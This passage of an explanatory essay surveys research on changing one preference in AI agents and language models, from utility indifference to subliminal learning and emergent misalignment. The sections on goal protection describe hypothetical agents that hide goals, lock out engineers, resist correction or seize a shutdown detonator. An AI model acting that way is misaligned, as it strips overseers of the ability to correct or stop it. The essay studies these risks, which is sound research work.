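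The proposed method would also be a strange way to change a single preference, because it adjusts people's particular preferences and their general policies about preferences until the two fit each other, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If Ruth gave up ice cream because she wanted all her pleasures to be healthy, the same policy would apply to her brother's birthday cake. Someone trying to change only one preference would consider that a side effect, but it is part of the method's aim.

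### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent that understands an edit to its desires may refuse it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only to produce paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It still wants paperclips while it decides, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will probably keep the old one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a similar view.

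If they are right, an attempt to change one preference could have side effects before the change happens. An AI that expects an engineer to edit its goals might hide them or lock the engineer out. Bruno would have such a motive, but Ruth would not, because she wants whichever flavour she enjoys more.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that goal protection depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In one of their models, the agent makes two choices at every step: what to do in the world, and which utility function to have at the next step. It adds up the utility it expects at all future steps, giving later ones less weight. There are three kinds of agent:

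- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on following its present plan even if it changes itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what its changed self would do.

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens in the game.

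Some invented figures show how each agent would respond. Suppose the AI earns 0.5 per move on average, and would earn 0.1 if it no longer cared about winning. Each move counts for 90% as much as the one before, so earning *x* on every move is worth *x*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*x*. The agents count from the first move after the command and calculate as follows.

| | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting its utility to 1 | Decision |
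|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Sends the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Does not send it |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can always get the maximum value by giving itself a utility function that everything satisfies. An ignorant agent might accidentally damage itself because it ignores how a modification will affect its later actions. If a realistic agent starts with the best plan by its original utility function, it will only adopt new plans that do equally well by that function in the situations it actually meets. For example, it might rewrite itself to run faster, but it would not give up chess.

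Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If the designers discover that they gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. For an engineer who wants to change one preference, a realistic agent is the safest to work on, because it will not casually damage its other preferences, but also the least cooperative, because it will resist changes to the target preference as well.

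### When a goal depends on beliefs

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects that the usual argument, like Hall's model, treats an agent's final goal as separate from its understanding of the world. An agent has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation can change as it learns. Suppose an AI with the goal of making paperclips is about to use up all the paper and all the people who could use paperclips. If it decides that objects nobody can use aren't paperclips, it will stop long before that point.

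More technical wording does not remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Nobody today would know how to carry out an instruction that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning materials.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale with a preference for ice cream. Suppose an engineer has programmed a machine to prefer vanilla, and it learns that its usual brand uses factory-made flavouring instead of vanilla beans. The machine might decide that the brand was never vanilla and switch to another. Its utility function would be the same, but its choice between the two brands would have changed. Even in a mind that keeps beliefs and preferences separate, then, changing a belief can change which options a preference favours.

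A defender of goal preservation could reply that the machine still has the goal of eating vanilla. Totschnig answers that keeping the wording of a goal the same gives people little control over what a machine will do. That seems right, but it shows only that goals can drift as an agent learns. The agent might still resist attempts to replace its goal as it currently understands it.

Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would therefore drop goals it found to have no such support. Tastes make this doubtful, since Ruth knows she has no reason for preferring vanilla and still prefers it. Totschnig could reply that people abandon careers and causes they come to see as worthless. But they presumably do so because they already care whether their projects are worthwhile, and a machine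 might fully understand the idea of worth without caring about it.

### Changing a goal to influence others

Miller and colleagues accept that a rational agent judges a change by its present goals, but argue that it will sometimes approve of the change anyway. Usually this requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of its utility function. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or else get nothing. If one of them visibly gives itself a horror of receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. Pretending to have the horror would not work on an opponent who could inspect the code. (If both agents adopt it, neither gets anything.)

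In a stranger example, an AI that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, but these are as good as any others by the AI's original goal.

The theorem about realistic agents does not rule out these cases, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes in the world. Miller's agents modify themselves because the world will react, like the person whose neighbour would hand over five marbles in return for a change of preference. Such a change could be very narrow, such as a change in the AI's attitude to a single colour of paperclip. But its effects on others are the reason for making it, so it could never meet a standard that counted those effects.

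Like Suber's machine, an agent could end up in a state it never wanted. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To build trust, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, after two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time.

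The agent could have prevented this by also giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss under its original goal, but it would then have acquired two new preferences instead of one.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to leave its goals unchanged, because it has nobody to influence. Fierce competition between equally powerful AIs, by contrast, might push them all towards nearly the same utility function.

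### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. The usual argument that it does appeals to means-rationality, which is about choosing suitable means to whatever ends one has. An agent violates means-rationality when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so its later failure to pursue that goal doesn't violate means-rationality.

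An online critic replied with the case of Marian, adapted from an example in the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They hold that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal if they will no longer have it when they fail.

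The critic seems to be right about Marian, because she wants a blue wall, not merely to paint for as long as she feels like it. The same goes for Macintosh's example of people who buy life insurance. The timing argument works better for goals that are supposed to end with the desire. If Ruth wants vanilla tomorrow only on condition that she still likes it then, losing her taste for it tonight would not frustrate anything she wants now.

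Decision theory also gives some support for goal protection. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that agents whose intrinsic desires are chosen at random have a bias towards preserving those desires. This bias is not a universal rule, and whether a particular machine has it will depend on its design. A realistic agent of the kind that Everitt and colleagues describe would refuse to abandon a goal even if doing so were perfectly rational.

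### Making an agent indifferent

Engineers can't always avoid resistance by building a machine that is unsure of its values and willing to ask about them. Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection shows why with an example called "Cake or Death". A machine thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that if it asks for guidance, the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, for a total of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and value each at one half, for a total of 1.5, so it avoids asking.

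Armstrong's other approach is to make the machine indifferent to whether its values change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) presents an early version, using the example of a person with a detonator who is ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. The AI would have a motive to seize the detonator. Convincing it that the explosives would never go off would give it a false belief, which could have unpredictable effects. Armstrong instead adjusts the AI's utilities so that, on average, it values being blown up exactly as much as surviving.

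Armstrong later adapted the method to changes of values. Let *u* be the machine's old utility function and *v* the new one. The procedure is as follows:

1. The engineers send a signal that tells the machine to change from *u* to *v*. The signal passes through a random device, which almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it permanently.
2. If the signal gets through, the machine adopts *v*.
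3. It subtracts the amount of *v* that it expects to get now that it has changed.
4. It adds the amount of *u* that it would have expected to get if the device had blocked the signal.

Leaving out constants from any earlier changes, the machine's utility function after the signal is

*U* = *v* − E(*v* | change) + E(*u* | no change),

where E stands for an expected value. The last two terms are the compensation. They are fixed when the change happens, so they affect how the machine values the change but not how it chooses afterwards.

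Suppose a robot has Ruth's original utilities, 10 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. Engineers plan to raise chocolate to 12 and leave vanilla at 10. Afterwards, the robot will eat one bowl of its favourite flavour. Here is how the robot would value the change with and without compensation.

| How the robot evaluates the future | No change, eats vanilla | Change, eats chocolate | Attitude to the change |
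|---|---|---|---|
| By its old utilities | 10 | 8 | Would pay up to 2 to prevent it |
| By the utilities it will have then | 10 | 12 | Would pay up to 2 to bring it about |
| With compensation | 10 | 12 − 12 + 10 = 10 | Indifferent |

After the change, the compensation subtracts 2 from everything, so chocolate is worth 10 and vanilla 8. The robot prefers chocolate by 2, as the engineers intended.

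The method also removes any motive for the robot to lobby for a different change. If it persuaded the engineers to make strawberry worth 30 instead, it would still expect 30 − 30 + 10 = 10.

The new preference still has its ordinary consequences. Like Ruth after a surgeon raised the value she places on chocolate to 12, the robot will now go out in the rain for its favourite flavour if it has only strawberry at home. The compensation doesn't change this choice, because it lowers the value of both options equally. It also doesn't help the engineers find the right part of a real machine to edit.

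Indifference also has side effects. Suppose that on the day before the change, someone offers the robot an extra 0.01 units of enjoyment to let them destroy all the world's chocolate that night. If it refuses, it expects 12 − 12 + 10 = 10. If it accepts, it will have only vanilla after the change, and it expects 10 − 10 + 10.01 = 10.01. It therefore accepts, even though it knows it will want chocolate tomorrow. Armstrong acknowledges that the machine will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He regards this as a requirement of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

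The robot can do badly even by its old values. Suppose it currently values eating a tub of vanilla today at 10 and eating it in a week at 11. The robot plans as though its present values will last, so it waits. By next week it prefers chocolate, and it never eats the vanilla. A person who knew that her tastes were about to change would have eaten it today.

Because the machine is indifferent to the change, it has no reason to preserve the equipment that makes the change possible. It might dismantle the equipment for parts, or build other machines that lack it. The engineers have to add separate motives to prevent this, and limit the indifference to changes made by the approved route.

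A machine that can rewrite itself poses a further problem because it might rewrite its utility function, which includes the indifference. Armstrong expects that such a machine would normally keep the indifference, but warns that this is not automatic. For instance, the machine might leave the compensation in place but give itself a stronger desire to defect in situations the compensation does not cover.

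## What happens when a language model is given a new preference

A language model contains billions of weights that together turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Unlike in Armstrong's robot, none of them is a number that an engineer wrote for chocolate. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make desired responses more likely. Direct editing changes chosen weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs. A preference here means a stable pattern of choice, whether or not the model likes anything.

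Because researchers can copy a model, they can give 50 copies 50 different tastes and compare each copy with the original.

### A favourite word

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each to pick one arbitrary item, such as "accordion" or "bolt cutter", from short lists of unrelated things. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Before training, the model picked the target item 27% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, the copies picked it 88% of the time.

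Jiang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the copies, using a measure they had built from a game. In the game, the player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns after each attempt only whether it succeeded. They ran the model on 300 transcripts of this game and compared its average internal activity just before and just after the text met the rule. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis. Pushing the activity one way along this axis made the model stick to its line of reasoning and write code with fewer comments, while pushing it the other way made the model express doubt and start again.

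After training, the preferred word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The change also appeared in ordinary sentences, such as one about entertainers who play the accordion on cruise ships. There the preferred word's score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of the other 49 words.

Jiang and colleagues believe that the "value axis" tracks a model's confidence in what it is doing, although the name suggests that the copies came to think more highly of accordions. The word's score rose when it was in the model's own response, but hardly at all when it was in the user's message. Raising an option's score in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often either. A second direction, also built from the game, seems closer to a measure of how good something is. Pushing an option along that direction raised how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%.

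The new preference had a side effect on programming. Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the copies 225 coding problems and asked them to use their favourite word when naming functions and variables. They then wrote shorter programs, with fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes about what kind of data a function expects). Asking them to use other words made little difference. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

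The instructions in this test fixed the word, so the copies could not choose it. If training had only added a constant amount to the value of the favourite word, the copies' choices between two programs that both used it would have stayed the same, but they changed. It is as if Ruth came to prefer chocolate and then stopped writing notes on any recipe that contained it.

Jiang and colleagues counted lines, comments and type hints, which doesn't show whether the programs still worked. The comparison in ordinary sentences could also miss a side effect on a single word, because it averages over 49 words. If a copy trained on "accordion" had also developed a stronger preference for "harmonica", the average would hardly have changed.

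### A favourite number

Models also acquire preferences that nobody meant to give them. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gives models favourite numbers. When models chose a number from 1 to 30, the favourite was 17 in 14 of 33 test conditions. When they chose from 1 to 20, the favourite was 14 in 12 conditions and 17 in only 2.

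In at least 12 conditions, the model's favourite number changed with the range, even though both ranges included 17. This could not happen if the model ranked the numbers consistently, because its favourite of thirty numbers would also be its favourite of any twenty that included it. These models may have no single ranking of numbers to edit.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, tried to shift such a preference by changing the activity of single neurons while the model ran, without changing its weights. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which usually favours 17 when choosing a number from 1 to 30. The model writes a two-digit number one digit at a time, so making it begin with 2 is one way to move its choice into the twenties.

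Two edits led to numbers starting with 2, but the first led to 24 and the second to 27. When Huang and Liu reworded the request, the first edit led to 23 and the second still led to 27. Anyone who checked only the first digit would have thought the edits did the same thing.

As the model processes a text, it stores intermediate results and uses them when it writes later digits. The edit that led to 27 came early enough to alter some of these results. The other edit came in the last layer, after the model had computed them. A further edit, made while the model was generating the second digit, turned 27 into 24. The early edit was large, more than twice the size of the normal output of the part of the layer it changed.

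Another edit changed the number but not the first digit. Here are the model's probabilities for three answers to one version of the request.

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| 15 | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| 23 | 0.000018% | 0.000010% |

Huang and Liu correctly predicted that this edit would favour 17 over 23. It raised the odds of 17 against 23 by about half, but it also made 17 less likely overall, and 15 overtook it. Similarly, a surgeon could strengthen Ruth's preference for vanilla over strawberry, as promised, and find that she now orders chocolate.

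Huang and Liu chose this wording for closer study because it was the only one of 18 in which the edit changed the model's favourite. Before the edit, the model had been almost undecided between 17 and 15. In the other wordings, the edit also shifted the odds from 17 towards 15, but not by enough to change the favourite. A test that recorded only the favourite would have missed the effect in all of them.

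Even the model's original preference for 17 held only for some ways of asking. Huang and Liu later tried twelve new ways of asking for a number from 1 to 30. The model answered 15 five times and 5, 17, 23 and 25 once each. The other three times, it reached the length limit without choosing.

Switching off one neuron made the model far more likely to choose 17 from the range 1 to 40, raising the share of such answers from 2% to 77% with new wordings. In tests for side effects, the model's answer for the range 1 to 20 changed from 13 to 5. On 571 arithmetic problems, the edit looked almost harmless on average, changing the probability of a correct answer by only 0.74 percentage points, but on one problem it changed that probability by 62 points. Many of the most sensitive problems were equations on which the model had been nearly undecided, and disabling comparable neurons had similar effects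 on them.

### Owls and random numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a list of numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the owl, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers.
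3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Training on the teacher's numbers often makes the student name the teacher's favourite animal, such as the owl, more than it did before. The instruction must therefore have changed the teacher's numbers, or the student could not have learned the preference from them. Random numbers have nothing to do with animals, so the instruction fails the choice standard, which requires choices unrelated to the target to stay the same.

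Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation based on linked tokens. A model computes a score for every token it might write next, and tokens with higher scores are more likely. It calculates all these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it cannot adjust every token's score independently. Making "owl" more likely might therefore also make "087" more likely.

A toy model with two dials and four tokens shows how this works. If the dials turn by *x* and *y*, suppose the scores change by these amounts:

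- "owl": *x*
- "087": 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*
- "412": *y*
- "530": 0

Turning the first dial up by 1 raises the score for "owl" by 1, but it also raises the score for "087" by 0.6. Turning the second dial down by 0.75 cancels the change to "087" but lowers the score for "412" by 0.75. The odds among the three numbers stay the same only if their scores all change by the same amount. The score for "530" never changes, so the changes to "087" and "412" must also be zero. If the first dial moves by *x* and the second by *y*, those changes are 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* and *y*. Both are zero only when *x* and *y* are zero, so the two dials can't raise "owl" without changing the odds among the numbers.

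The links cannot be the whole story, because the transmission depends on how researchers train the student. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are the trained tables, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks. For one model, the best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for owls and eagles, while a preference for dolphins never came through. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

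Training all the weights does not give the model more dials for choosing its next token, so the shortage of dials cannot by itself force the student to adopt the teacher's favourite animal. A student can learn the teacher's numbers directly, but Nief and colleagues suggest that some students learn them by adopting the preference that shaped them. They do not know why this happens in some training runs and not in others.

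The new preference also depends heavily on context, including the name the opening instruction gives the model. Before training, one model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. It was then trained on numbers generated by a model that loved wolves, with an opening instruction that called it Qwen. After training, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same instruction, 19.9% under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no instruction. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching off the add-on at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

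Nief and colleagues measured preferences by searching the answers for the target animal's name, which they acknowledge can mislead. Students trained to prefer dragonflies often answered with bees. The search did not count those answers, so it would miss a preference that spread from one insect to another. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public, so the dependence on rank may not apply there.

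### Confusing different kinds of good

Owls and "087" have no obvious connection, but other links may arise because a model treats different kinds of goodness as partly the same. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good. They wrote four versions of each, with anywhere from no grammatical errors to several. Morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences, so a rater who judged them separately would give moral and grammatical ratings that were almost uncorrelated.

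People's grammar ratings barely correlated with their moral ratings (0.05), but in the model Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Bad grammar did not lower the model's moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's.

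In a second set of sentences, Cho and colleagues kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated much more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the object's real price (0.24).

The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues used sentences that were about equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar. This suggests that being unusual does not alone explain why immoral and ungrammatical sentences get low ratings.

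To find out whether the moral judgement was affecting the other two, they compared the model's internal activity on 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. The average difference gave them a moral direction. Simply removing the activity along this direction did not work reliably, so they reversed it. If *x* is the activity and *v* is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, the new activity is

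*x′* = *x* − 2(*x* · *v*)*v*.

Subtracting (*x* · *v*)*v* once would remove the moral component, and subtracting it twice flips its sign.

On a separate set of moral scenarios, the reversal reduced the correlation between the model's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At some layers, it improved the model's ratings of grammar. The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

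The moral direction had evidently been interfering with the model's other judgements. Cho and colleagues describe the reversal as a repair, but it also made the model worse at judging morality. An engineer who had wanted to change only the model's moral ratings would have had to explain two side effects, even though both were improvements.

The researchers suspect that models confuse morality with grammar and price because ordinary language uses "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike. The confusion was already present in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and it did not consistently decrease with model size. The link between morality and grammar was largely absent from the closed commercial models they tested, although some still confused morality with price.

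The experiment measured ratings, not choices, so it cannot show whether a model that calls a sentence ungrammatical would avoid writing it. It also covered only three kinds of value, so it would not have revealed whether humour or beauty is mixed up with morality too.

### Looking for effects nobody predicted

Cho and colleagues knew which confusions they were looking for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can find side effects without a list of what to look for. It gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change, then has a second model describe how the two sets of responses differ. A third model uses this description to guess which version wrote each of some new responses. If it guesses better than chance, the method keeps the description. To check the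 method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt various personalities. The method detected the personality every time, even when the prompts were about other subjects.

They then applied it to a version of Llama 3 8B in which they had changed ten facts, one after another. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The edits had gone well by the usual measures. The model's accuracy on the new answers averaged 98.3%, and a standard yes-or-no test of its personality and values showed almost no change.

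The longer responses were stranger. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It tended to turn conversations into assessments, with diagnostic labels and rating scales. It also justified harm or deception more readily.

The Tirana edit probably accounts for Albania. Two other edits, about a Soviet missile and a death in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, might explain the rest of the geography. But all ten edits were made to the same model, so the experiment cannot show which edit caused which effect. A simple test would be to repeat the search without the Tirana edit.

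It is harder to see why changing ten facts would affect a model's ethics. The differences were also modest. On prompts about personality and values, the third model would typically pick out the edited version about 63% of the time when given a description that passed the test and one response from each version, compared with 50% by guessing.

Pope and colleagues found side effects in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but on only one of two sets of prompts. On the same prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts that asked the model to finish sentences about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 did. The altered model gave vaguer answers and made more mistakes about who people were.

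Because the method examines only short responses, it would probably miss a side effect that appeared towards the end of a long conversation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports the best-known case of a narrow change spreading. Models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in other ways, such as giving malicious advice. Other researchers reproduced the effect in several model families and sizes. Betley and colleagues later trained models on old-fashioned bird names, and some of the models began to answer like people from an earlier century.

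Training on insecure code changed more than how the models wrote code. Cho and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harm are close together in a model's internal activity before the training starts, so training a model towards one kind partly trains it towards the others. Consistent with this, several groups have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can account for much of the bad behaviour. But Cho and colleagues have not yet tested whether bad behaviour spreads in the same models that confuse different kinds of value.

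Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found similar evidence. Narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. It caused much more bad behaviour on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity on a question before training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Engineers might use such predictions to decide where to look for side effects.

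They also tried to teach the narrow task without the broad effects by varying the learning schedule, but no schedule they tried produced a model that learned the task as well and clearly behaved better elsewhere. Such a schedule may still exist, since they varied it for only one narrow task.

Narrow training can also damage a value that earlier training was meant to instil. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that when models that had learned compassion for animals were then trained to be helpful, their compassion scores fell to 1.12 standard deviations below those of a model that had never had the compassion training. When they were trained to write code instead, their scores ended up about level with that model's. The proposed explanation is that helpfulness overlaps more with compassion inside the model than coding does. The scores cannot show whether the helpfulness training erased the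 compassion or only suppressed it, in which case a different prompt might bring it back.

Some of the apparent spread from one preference to others may come from the training procedure itself. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a model to show one trait also changed untargeted traits, but much of that change did not depend on which trait the researchers chose. They estimated the effect of training without any particular target trait. For ordinary training on examples, this estimate alone predicted the changes in other traits fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

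Side effects do not reliably run in both directions. If training a model to be ruthless also makes it boastful, training it to be boastful may not make it ruthless. The correlation between effects in the two directions was only 0.18 with ordinary training on examples, and 0.56 with a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own responses. The best predictor of one model's side effects was how another model changed after the same training.

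### Training that does not spread enough

Companies that want their models to behave well have the opposite problem, which is getting the effects of training to spread. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of improving the conduct of older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test, but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from the test. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

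Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the study of favourite words, describes the same difficulty in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible with the evidence that narrow training spreads. A new preference can fail to appear in situations where its designers want it and still affect things they meant to leave alone. The student that preferred wolves when somebody called it Qwen had learned this from lists of numbers, and its preference was too narrow to count as a general love of wolves. Training can also strengthen whatever else would produce the desired responses. A model might write insecure code because it is generally willing to do harm, or answer a familiar kind of dilemma well because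 it has learned what such dilemmas look like. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this idea, because their more successful methods gave the models reasons and examples that apply well beyond the test.

Ruth's surgeon would want the reverse, a change that doesn't spread. Training on specific cases therefore looks more promising than teaching general principles, just as changing how chocolate ice cream tastes to Ruth would affect less of her life than changing what she thinks about pleasure. But the lack of improvement in Kutasov and colleagues' audits does not show that training on test cases had no side effects, because the audits looked for misbehaviour. If the same training had given the models a new favourite number, the auditors would have had no reason to notice.
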